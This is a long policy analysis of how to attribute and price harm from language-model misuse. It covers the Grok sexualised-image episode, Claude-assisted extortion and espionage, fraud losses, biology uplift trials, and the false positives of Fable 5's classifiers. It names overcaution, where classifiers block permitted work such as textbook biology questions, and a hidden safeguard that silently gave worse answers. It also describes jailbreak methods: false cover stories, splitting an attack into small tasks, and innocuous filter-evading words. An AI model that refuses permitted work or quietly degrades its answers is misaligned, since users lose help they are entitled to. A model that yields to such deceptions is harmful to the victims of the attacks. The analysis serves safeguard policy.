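|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other two models remain available | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No language models exist | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Whatever existed when the model came out | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley share | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 2 |

Comparing each model with a world without any such models assigns every provider the full two points, so adding these up counts the same harm three times. Comparing each model with what existed on its release date gives the right total but assigns all of it to the first provider. The second and third providers could then release equally dangerous models a week later and report no added risk.

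The last row uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. The method gives each model the average of what it adds across every possible order of the models. Three models have six possible orders. In each order, the first model adds two points and the others add nothing. Each model comes first in two of the six orders, so its average is (2 × 2) ÷ 6, or two-thirds of a point.

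The method also works for unequal models. Suppose there are only two, and attackers succeed 3% of the time with the better one and 2% with the worse. If the better model comes first, it adds two points and the other adds nothing. If it comes second, each adds one point. Averaging the two orders gives the better model a share of 1.5 points and the worse model 0.5. Removing the worse model would still make no difference to attackers.

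The marginal risk is rarely zero, because some blocked attackers give up instead of switching models. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are spread evenly over the three models and one provider blocks its share completely. If a quarter of the blocked attackers return to their old methods, about 83 attempts drop from a 3% to a 1% chance of success. That prevents about 1.7 attacks a year, or $1.7 million of harm, so a safeguard that costs $2 million would still fail the test.

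Models also differ in how hard they are to jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker who compares them will choose the cheapest to jailbreak, and stronger safeguards on the other three won't stop him. Such comparisons are useful for setting a baseline, because a provider scoring a jailbreak of its own model would otherwise choose which rival models to compare it with.

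### Which baseline for which decision

A provider deciding today which of ten reported jailbreaks to fix first can't change which other models are available, so the baseline should include them. Anthropic's scale suits this decision well. It would be better still if the assessor recorded two levels, one measured against everything available and one measured only against tools other than language models. A jailbreak that scored CJS-0 on the first and CJS-3 on the second would be a low priority for a single provider to fix, but worth discussing among all providers.

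A safeguard that every provider could adopt should be judged against a baseline without language models, with the three models treated as a group. If the safeguard costs each provider $2 million a year and works perfectly, the three spend $6 million and prevent $20 million of harm. If everyone a provider blocks switches to another model, a provider acting alone prevents nothing, but the last of the three to adopt the safeguard prevents the whole $20 million. So even providers that care only about the public could each wait for the others. A regulator, or an agreement that takes effect only when all have signed, would solve this problem. California's transparency law comes close to the right baseline for this purpose because it excludes other large models from the baseline, whereas NIST's draft on misuse includes them.

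Neither baseline suits a company about to release the first model with a dangerous ability. It should compare the world with its model to the world just before release, and count the full two points. It could fairly object that a rival will release something similar in six months, so its own release adds two points for only half a year, or about $10 million of harm in the example. But the company can only guess at the rival's plans, and the rival may be rushing because of the first company. If the model is open-weight, the developer also can't withdraw it, and every other provider will have to include it in the baseline from then on.

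Shapley shares are most useful for dividing a bill. If the three providers had to pay for the $20 million of harm, or to fund repairs to the software that attackers exploit, each would owe about $6.7 million, and none could avoid paying by pointing to the other two. When a fourth equal model appears, each share drops to half a point, but the total stays at two. The method becomes difficult when the models differ a lot, because someone has to estimate how attackers would do with every possible combination of them. Three models make eight combinations, including the one with no models, and twenty make more than a million. The shares would probably have to be estimated roughly from each model's ability and number of users.

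Shares like these also shouldn't replace evidence about a particular attack. If investigators know that a criminal used one company's model to break into a hospital, that company supplied the help, and the fact that two competitors would have done the same is a poor excuse.

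## What documented cases and trials show about victims and costs

Investigators can rarely connect a particular harm to a particular model. The sexual images that people made with Grok in the winter of 2025 are an exception, because the chatbot posted them publicly under its own name. Computer intrusions are also fairly well documented, since providers can read their own logs. Only rough totals exist for fraud. No known mass-casualty attack with a biological or chemical weapon has depended on a language model, so the evidence on those attacks comes from experiments.

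### Sexual images made with Grok

On 23 and 24 December 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, introduced a button that let people edit pictures on the social network X, including those posted by others. Users could also ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result in the same public thread. Within days, people were asking Grok to undress women and children in pictures. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controlled xAI and X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

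Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok's account posted about 312,000 images in nine days and over 4.4 million in the next nine. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classified about 65% as sexualised, which implies some three million sexualised images of women, men and children.

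The Center's estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 of the 20,000 images sampled. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total for the period as 4.6 million images, and the same share of that total is about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

These are counts of images, and nobody knows how many people they depict. The Center's definition of a sexualised image included swimwear, and some users may have been editing pictures of themselves. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 images as "child sexual abuse material", a narrower category than the Center's. But even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real women who hadn't agreed to it, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.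 For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, a specialised site that has since shut down, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak.

None of this required a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability at X. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) instead treats a fabricated picture of an identifiable person as that person's personal information, even though what it depicts is false. The companies therefore needed that person's consent, and they had no process for getting it. They argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate, but the regulator disagreed because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

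xAI had in fact thought about this kind of misuse. Its privacy assessment mentioned that someone could use the model to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. As a precaution, besides its other safeguards, xAI limited how much people could do without logging in, so that it could identify a "bad actor" and close the account. It rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada points out that xAI never considered a large number of users doing it at once. The company's threat model had the right victim but the wrong attacker, a few determined abusers instead of a crowd of ordinary customers.

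xAI also didn't assess Grok's public account separately. It reasoned that the account processed no new data and was only another way to reach the same service. That is true of the data, but the account published every picture it made, whereas pictures from the Grok app stayed private unless the user shared them. X made a similar omission. According to Vergnolle, EU law required X to assess the risks its service posed to society, and none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok. One of them classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

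### What the images cost X

X may have gained in the short term. On 6 January its head of product announced that traffic over four days had produced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Vergnolle cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A provider that counted only its own losses might well have thought a team of that size was enough.

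Losses that could change the companies' decisions have been slow to arrive. In June 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its finding that both companies had broken the law, but it can't fine them. After the investigation it asked for the power to fine companies and order them to comply. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in mid-October, was still open after nine months and had produced no provisional finding on illegal images. The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished in early December. The companies also face lawsuits, so the eventual bill could be large, but a manager deciding in December 2025 how many safety staff to hire would have had to discount it heavily.

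### Whether a safeguard would have stopped them

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and xAI began blocking requests to that account for sexualised pictures of real people. The number of images then fell significantly, as did the share showing people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from the last week of December and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. By 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10%. The lower share alone would have reduced the number of such images by about four fifths.

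This is some of the best evidence that a provider's safeguard can prevent harm to third parties, but the samples came from Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues reported two weeks later that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private, so some of the fall may be misuse that moved there. X told the Canadian regulator that its measures had cut violations by about half, but did not specify the baseline.

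X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who got round the filters with innocent words such as "paint" and "floss". Such users may explain some of the images, but they would have been the hardest to stop, and most of the images stopped appearing when the companies imposed fairly simple limits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that the companies "could likely have prevented" the harmful images with robust safeguards from the start, while keeping the editing feature. It also noted that they took more than ten days to introduce technical measures after learning of the problem on 28 December.

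A limit on Grok protects people much less when their pictures are on specialised sites. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That count includes pages that merely used a politician's name to attract searches. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were live. Another 22 members had their biographies or portraits on pages that linked to an app for making such images.

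Shultz and colleagues say most of this harm is on small and often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms. They recommend putting duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts. This is a kind of downstream defence, though they want it to take effect before anyone creates an image.

### Intrusions with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a single criminal who used the company's coding agent to steal data from possibly 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid sums ranging from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

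The organisations suffered a traditional kind of harm, a breach of confidentiality in their own systems. But the stolen files included patients' records and bank details, so the theft also put at risk patients who had used neither Claude nor the computers the criminal broke into. Anthropic lost a customer and some staff time, but its own systems were unharmed, as far as anyone has reported.

Three months later, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. These included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

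In both campaigns the attackers lied to the model about who they were. The criminal gave it a standing cover story that the work was authorised security testing. The Chinese group's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked proper in isolation. Refusal training failed because the requests were dual use and Claude could not check the story.

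The sustained pattern of the Chinese group's activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a provider can recognise misuse more easily from many requests than from one. It also shows the harm in waiting for a pattern to emerge, since the handful of victims had already lost their data.

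Claude helped the espionage group by saving labour. The group used mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools, which a state agency could presumably have run without help, so an assessor who looked only for things Claude could do that a human hacker couldn't would have found almost no marginal risk. But Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If the team could keep up that ratio, it could run five to ten times as many operations with the same people. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, and somebody had to check them.

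### Later threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, concentrated in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until it evaded detection. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

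Other attackers, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to a criminal collective called ShinyHunters, stole data for extortion. They often broke into a software supplier to reach its customers. One such intrusion exposed about 200 client organisations, and another exposed thousands. The people in those clients' databases are customers of a company that bought software from the company a Claude user attacked, and very few of them will ever hear that Claude was involved.

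The same attackers were both intruders and misusers. They stole a company's keys to its AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the account holder was itself a victim, better checks on who opens an account would not have stopped the attackers, but ordinary security at the company might have. Such security helps protect both the company and outsiders, as it does when it keeps a home computer from being hijacked.

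In some of the 2026 cases, the provider itself was the victim. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs of copying its models. One of these copying cases was the only case in the whole set that involved Anthropic's newest classes of model. Because copying harms the company itself, it has a stronger reason to look for copying than for fraud against others, and it probably finds a larger share of the copying.

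Other companies have reported similar findings. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, OpenAI reported acting against more than 40 networks since early 2024, most of which were adding AI to old methods. A month later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers who got round Gemini's refusals by posing as students or players in a hacking competition. It also described Russian malware, used against Ukraine, that sent requests to an open-weight model and ran the commands it got back. Google could do nothing about those requests because the model wasn't its own.

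### Losses from fraud

Official figures on AI-assisted fraud are recent and crude. The FBI first gave separate figures for complaints with a connection to AI in its internet crime report for 2025. It counted about 22,000 such complaints, with losses of roughly $900 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in reported losses of all kinds.

The true share could be much higher. A victim who saw a fake celebrity video may mention AI in her complaint, but the pensioner who got a well-written letter has no reason to. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, fifty times the $800 in the invented scam example, which suggests the figures mostly reflect large investment frauds. People who lose $800 often don't report it. But the category also includes cloned voices and fake videos as well as text, and many of these frauds would have succeeded in some form without AI. The $900 million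 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm that language models add.

The figures also don't show whose model the criminals used. Pressure falls on the organisations that deliver the fraud to its victims. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission says Meta has done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. There were millions of these advertisements, and people in the EU saw them billions of times. Some used AI-made imitations of public figures to recommend an investment. The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it confirms its preliminary view.

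The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers and share warnings with banks, both downstream defences. But Meta sells the advertising space, so its incentives are not obviously better than a model provider's. The Commission found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through four of Meta's annual assessments.

Models also help potential victims. In the same October report, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as others used it to run one. This is encouraging, but the estimate compares numbers of uses, and a fraudster can send a letter written in one use to thousands of people.

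### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record, a news site about computer crime, reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's own investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, using fake job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The tool was one of Binance's own. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post, thought this was the only new element and that the attackers could have managed every other step without AI. The amount stolen is about seven times all the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures for 2025. Yet the theft fits the oldest kind of threat model, because Binance owned the tool and the systems around it, outsiders got control of something they had no right to, and the thieves robbed the company that could have restricted the tool.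 The theft shows that owners who bear their own losses will not always prevent them, even though they have a reason to.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who was harmed, and how much | Security property lost | Loss to the provider | Would a safeguard at the provider have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made with Grok | Mostly women, some children; an estimated 1.8 to 3 million images | None | Investigations and lawsuits; record engagement at the time | Most of the public images, probably |
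| Data extortion with Claude, 2025 | Up to 17 or more organisations, and people in their files; demands of $75,000 to over $500,000 | Confidentiality, at the victims | Staff time and a customer | Refusals failed; account bans came after the thefts |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of them breached | Confidentiality, at the victims | Staff time and some accounts | Monitoring stopped it, but not before some breaches |
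| Intrusions with Claude, 2026 | Thousands of organisations, mostly through their suppliers | Confidentiality, at the victims | Staff time and some accounts | In part; some attackers used stolen access |
| AI-related fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | About 22,000 complaints; roughly $900 million | Often none | Unknown, probably small | Unknown; many models would serve |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Binance; about $6.3 billion | Integrity of Binance's tool, at least | None known for any model's developer | The tool was Binance's to protect |

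In the four cases where investigators know which model the attackers used, the provider's direct loss was small compared with the harm, as the owner-loss calculation predicts. Anthropic still looked for the misuse and reported it publicly, which a company that counted only immediate costs might not have done. Its conduct doesn't show whether it acted to build a reputation for vigilance or out of concern for the victims.

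### Misuse that nobody counts

These cases are a poor basis for estimating rates. Anthropic says the ones it published "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. A provider can choose what to disclose, and it has reasons to prefer cases it caught. It also sees only misuse of its own models, and no provider is in a position to report on an attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

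Successful prevention is also hard to observe. If a filter refuses a fraudster and he gives up, the provider may have a record of one blocked request among millions and no way to tell whether it saved anybody $800. Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable and Mythos models in this period, apart from the copying case. It attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if attackers had avoided the new models because older ones were good enough, or if they had become better at hiding.

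Complaints are a poor guide to the number of victims. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. If only 1% of the 1.8 million images had depicted Canadians, there would have been 18,000 such images. xAI could not attempt a count for its separate app because it had no reliable method.

### Trials with novices

Researchers have tried to measure how much language models help with biological weapons by giving some beginners a model and others only the internet, then comparing their results on the same task. The first such trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, found no statistically significant benefit from the models of that time.

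The most realistic trial so far took place in a laboratory between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. They were randomly assigned to work with or without language models. Of those who could use the models, 5.2% completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

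Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the main result shows little beyond the difficulty of the work for beginners. The results for individual tasks are more informative. The group with models did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

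A threat model needs an estimate of the effect on a whole project. Suppose a project has five steps that beginners rarely complete, and a model multiplies the chance of success at each step by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 would make the whole project about five times as likely to succeed (1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4). At the lower end of the range, the project would be less than a quarter as likely to succeed as without the model, and at the upper end, more than 120 times as likely. These assumptions are too simple, since a step that half of all beginners already manage can't become 2.62 times as likely. But the spread of results shows why people can read the same trial as reassuring or alarming.

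Trials on paper or at a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biological problems, some of them for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where the two could be compared. Nine in ten said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

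Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a smaller trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%, each plus or minus about 13 points. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger protection, and released it with additional safeguards against biological misuse.

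The written and laboratory results probably differ because a model can supply knowledge and planning, which is most of what a written test requires, but can't give a beginner practical laboratory skill. NIST's advice to look at the attacker's other obstacles therefore seems right, and so does Rescorla's emphasis on controlling materials. The written results still matter, because someone with laboratory experience but no knowledge of dangerous viruses might gain a lot from a model. The laboratory trial recruited only novices, so it provides little evidence about such people.

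All of these trials also tested models from 2025 or earlier. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results were published in February 2026. Developers have since released much stronger models, which can guide a user through a long task instead of answering one question at a time. To learn whether its next model would raise the 5.2%, a developer has to run the trial before release, with enough participants that the result doesn't depend on four or five people.

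## What safeguards for third parties cost the provider's customers

The limits that X put on Grok in January 2026 protected women in photographs by restricting what X's own users could do. When a language model refuses a paying customer's request, the customer usually gets nothing in return, because the filter protects strangers from the model's customers. Someone who buys a lock, by contrast, puts up with occasional jams because the lock protects her own property.

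Safeguards affect all customers, though most mean no harm. The provider blocks some of their requests, stores their conversations, may ask who they are, and uses their fees to pay for filters. Rescorla describes the user and the provider as "in opposition" over blocked content, and an honest user can switch to an open-weight model as easily as a criminal can. So the provider gets complaints from annoyed customers and loses money when they leave, while the third parties it protects don't know that it did anything.

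Wrongly blocking requests can also harm third parties, because some of the blocked customers are protecting them. If a consultant can't test a hospital's network, its patients' records are less safe. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised a similar concern when the American government's restrictions took Claude Fable 5 offline in June.

### Claude Fable 5's four categories

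Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch a conversation and can stop the main model from answering. When one of them fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The cyber classifiers sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after the June dispute:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 was meant to do |
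|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, stalkerware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in; writing code that exploits a flaw; finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify trustworthy customers |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow much of it, but block "a large fraction" |
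| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, responding to a break-in, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work. For example, a penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission. Fable 5 blocks her requests along with a criminal's because the two can look exactly alike, and the difference lies in who she is and what her client has agreed to.

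Even the prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practise getting past antivirus software or copying data out of a network to see whether an alarm goes off. Anthropic blocks this anyway because it thinks attackers would gain far more from the help than defenders would.

The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic considers probably harmless, which it calls the "safety margin". Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5's other abilities widely, so it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

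Some of the frustrated users were security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable refused anything even indirectly related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to the older model (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*). Secure coding is in the benign category, so in Suiche's case the classifier was blocking work that Anthropic wanted to allow.

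### Wrong blocks and missed attacks

One can think of a classifier as scoring each request by how dangerous it looks and blocking everything above a threshold. Some harmless requests look more dangerous than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests from customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers send a million requests about computer security and 1,000 of them are harmful:

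| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 1,000 | 900 | 990 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Share of all blocks that are mistakes | 92% | 98% |

Even with the narrow margin, which blocks only 1% of harmless requests, most blocked requests are harmless because harmful ones are so rare. Widening the margin blocks 90 more harmful requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 harmless requests for each harmful one.

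If a wrongful block costs a customer an average of $2 in lost time, the wider margin is worthwhile when each harmful request it stops would have caused more than $888 in damage. The damage from helping someone break into a hospital would easily exceed that. A fraudulent letter that costs one pensioner $800 would fall just short, so a margin this wide would be hard to justify for ordinary fraud. If half the blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere, the break-even figure doubles to $1,776.

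A provider that counted only its own losses would choose a narrower margin, since annoyed customers cancel subscriptions and little of the $888 ever comes back to it. (Liability can push a provider the other way, towards blocking too much.)

A more accurate classifier can miss fewer harmful requests and also block fewer harmless ones. But improving accuracy takes time, and providers often accept more of one mistake to get fewer of the other. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks related to hacking, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

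### Published measurements

The extra computing that filters require has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with weapons of mass destruction. They cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor that the company described in January 2026 added only about 1% to the computing needed and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

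Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes using this method to detect hacking. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic and passes on whatever seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines only those conversations. If a full check costs a quarter as much as answering the request, but only one request in 25 needs it, full checks add an average of 1% to the cost.

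Wrongful blocks have been a bigger problem for Fable's customers than the computing the safeguards require. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't an error rate, and it counts sessions, each of which can contain many requests. It also averages over people with very different jobs, and a security consultant could trigger a classifier much more often than a novelist.

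An outside test from around the time of the launch shows how uneven the blocking was. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unnamed tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 exam questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that Opus 4.8 answered them all and Fable 5 blocked 43, or 36%:

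| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the tester chose half the subjects for being in or near biology and chemistry. The zero for computer security doesn't contradict the researchers' complaints, since they were mostly asking for practical help and the exam tested textbook knowledge. In the tester's command-line tool, a block returned an error message instead of an answer from the older model, which can halt a long automated job.

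The classifier may have been working as intended when it flagged the harmless giraffe question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%. Students and patients benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

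In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of the company's coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. The company also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 often had to refuse, so some requests that were correctly blocked under the old rules now go through. The announcement doesn't separate the effect of the rule change from any gain in accuracy.

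Under the new rule, the model may search source code, which programmers write, but not compiled programs, which companies usually ship. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a clever way to guess whether a customer is a defender without asking, though anyone can read the code of open-source software. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Anthropic's less capable Opus 5.

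### Stored conversations

Filters that look at one request at a time miss attackers who split a job into innocent-looking pieces, as the Chinese espionage group did with Claude in 2025. To catch them, a provider has to keep conversations and compare them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic, including that of business customers, for 30 days. It promised not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

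Many businesses found this hard to accept, particularly in regulated industries. A law firm can't easily let another company keep its clients' secrets, and a bank may have to tell its own customers about every new firm that holds their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a compromise it worked out with more than 100 businesses. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search the records for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

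The compromise works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password or an employee is misusing the bank's account, because the bank wants to stop them as much as any outside victim does. It works badly if the people running the company are misusing the model, since they would receive the warning about themselves. That risk may be acceptable with a large bank that has its own regulators, but it would be unwise to offer the same terms to any company that asked.

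The customers got this compromise because they were valuable and organised. Anthropic consulted every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, but future victims of hacking had no obvious representative for it to consult.

### Access for vetted customers

If a penetration tester differs from a criminal only in who they are, the obvious remedy is for the provider to check its customers. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is for customers the company has checked. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations to apply through two expanded programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

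Anthropic manually vetted the users it exempted from its classifiers, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. OpenAI, which admits that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", has a similar programme for selected life science institutions. It considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use.

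Vetting shifts much of the burden from honest professionals in general to those who can't pass the check. A big security company has a compliance department to fill in the forms, but a student who finds flaws in her spare time, or the only IT worker at a rural clinic, may have little proof that their work is legitimate. Access can also depend on nationality. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

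A vetted account is also more useful to a thief than an ordinary one. In 2026, extortionists stole a company's keys to its AI service and used one of them for about three weeks. With looser safeguards, they might have done more damage in that time. So it makes sense for Anthropic to ask about an applicant's security as well as its intentions.

### Who entitled a company to judge its customers?

Nobody elected Anthropic to decide which biology questions are too dangerous to answer, and the people it protects didn't ask it to. One answer is that it needs no mandate, because a refusal only withholds help. A locksmith can decline to teach lock-picking to a man who won't say whose lock he wants to open. The locksmith isn't punishing the man, who can go to another locksmith, and if he knew the man planned a burglary, helping could be a crime. A provider can also refuse, because it owns its computers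 and its customers agree to its terms.

Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the filters on similar grounds. He argues that Anthropic was never going to sell everyone an unfiltered Mythos, so customers who disliked Fable's filters could keep using Opus 4.8 and were no worse off. Interconnects, in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, found the cyber and biology filters frustrating but still thought Anthropic was "definitely within its power" to impose them.

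These arguments are convincing for a new ability that one company has just developed. They are weaker if every leading provider blocks the same thing, because a few companies' terms of service then work much like a law that no legislature passed. They also don't cover keeping a month of conversations or reporting customers to the police, which go well beyond declining to help.

Customers can only agree to restrictions they know about. Fable 5 launched with an additional safeguard that, without notifying the user, made it less useful for building large language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reasons. The company worried that AI could endanger the public by speeding up its own development, and it noted that its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

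Anthropic may well have been sincere about the danger, but the restriction would also have hindered its competitors. Critics included safety researchers who usually side with the company. According to Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. That benefits customers, but a customer who unknowingly gets a deliberately worse answer can't complain or go elsewhere. The company made the safeguard visible within days and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

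Restrictions can also serve a government. The jailbreak that led to the American export controls in June had produced a list of software flaws and code to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, working closely with the government, and the controls ended on 30 June. The new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's tests were right, its customers put up with those extra flags for very little added protection of third parties, though they did get the model back.

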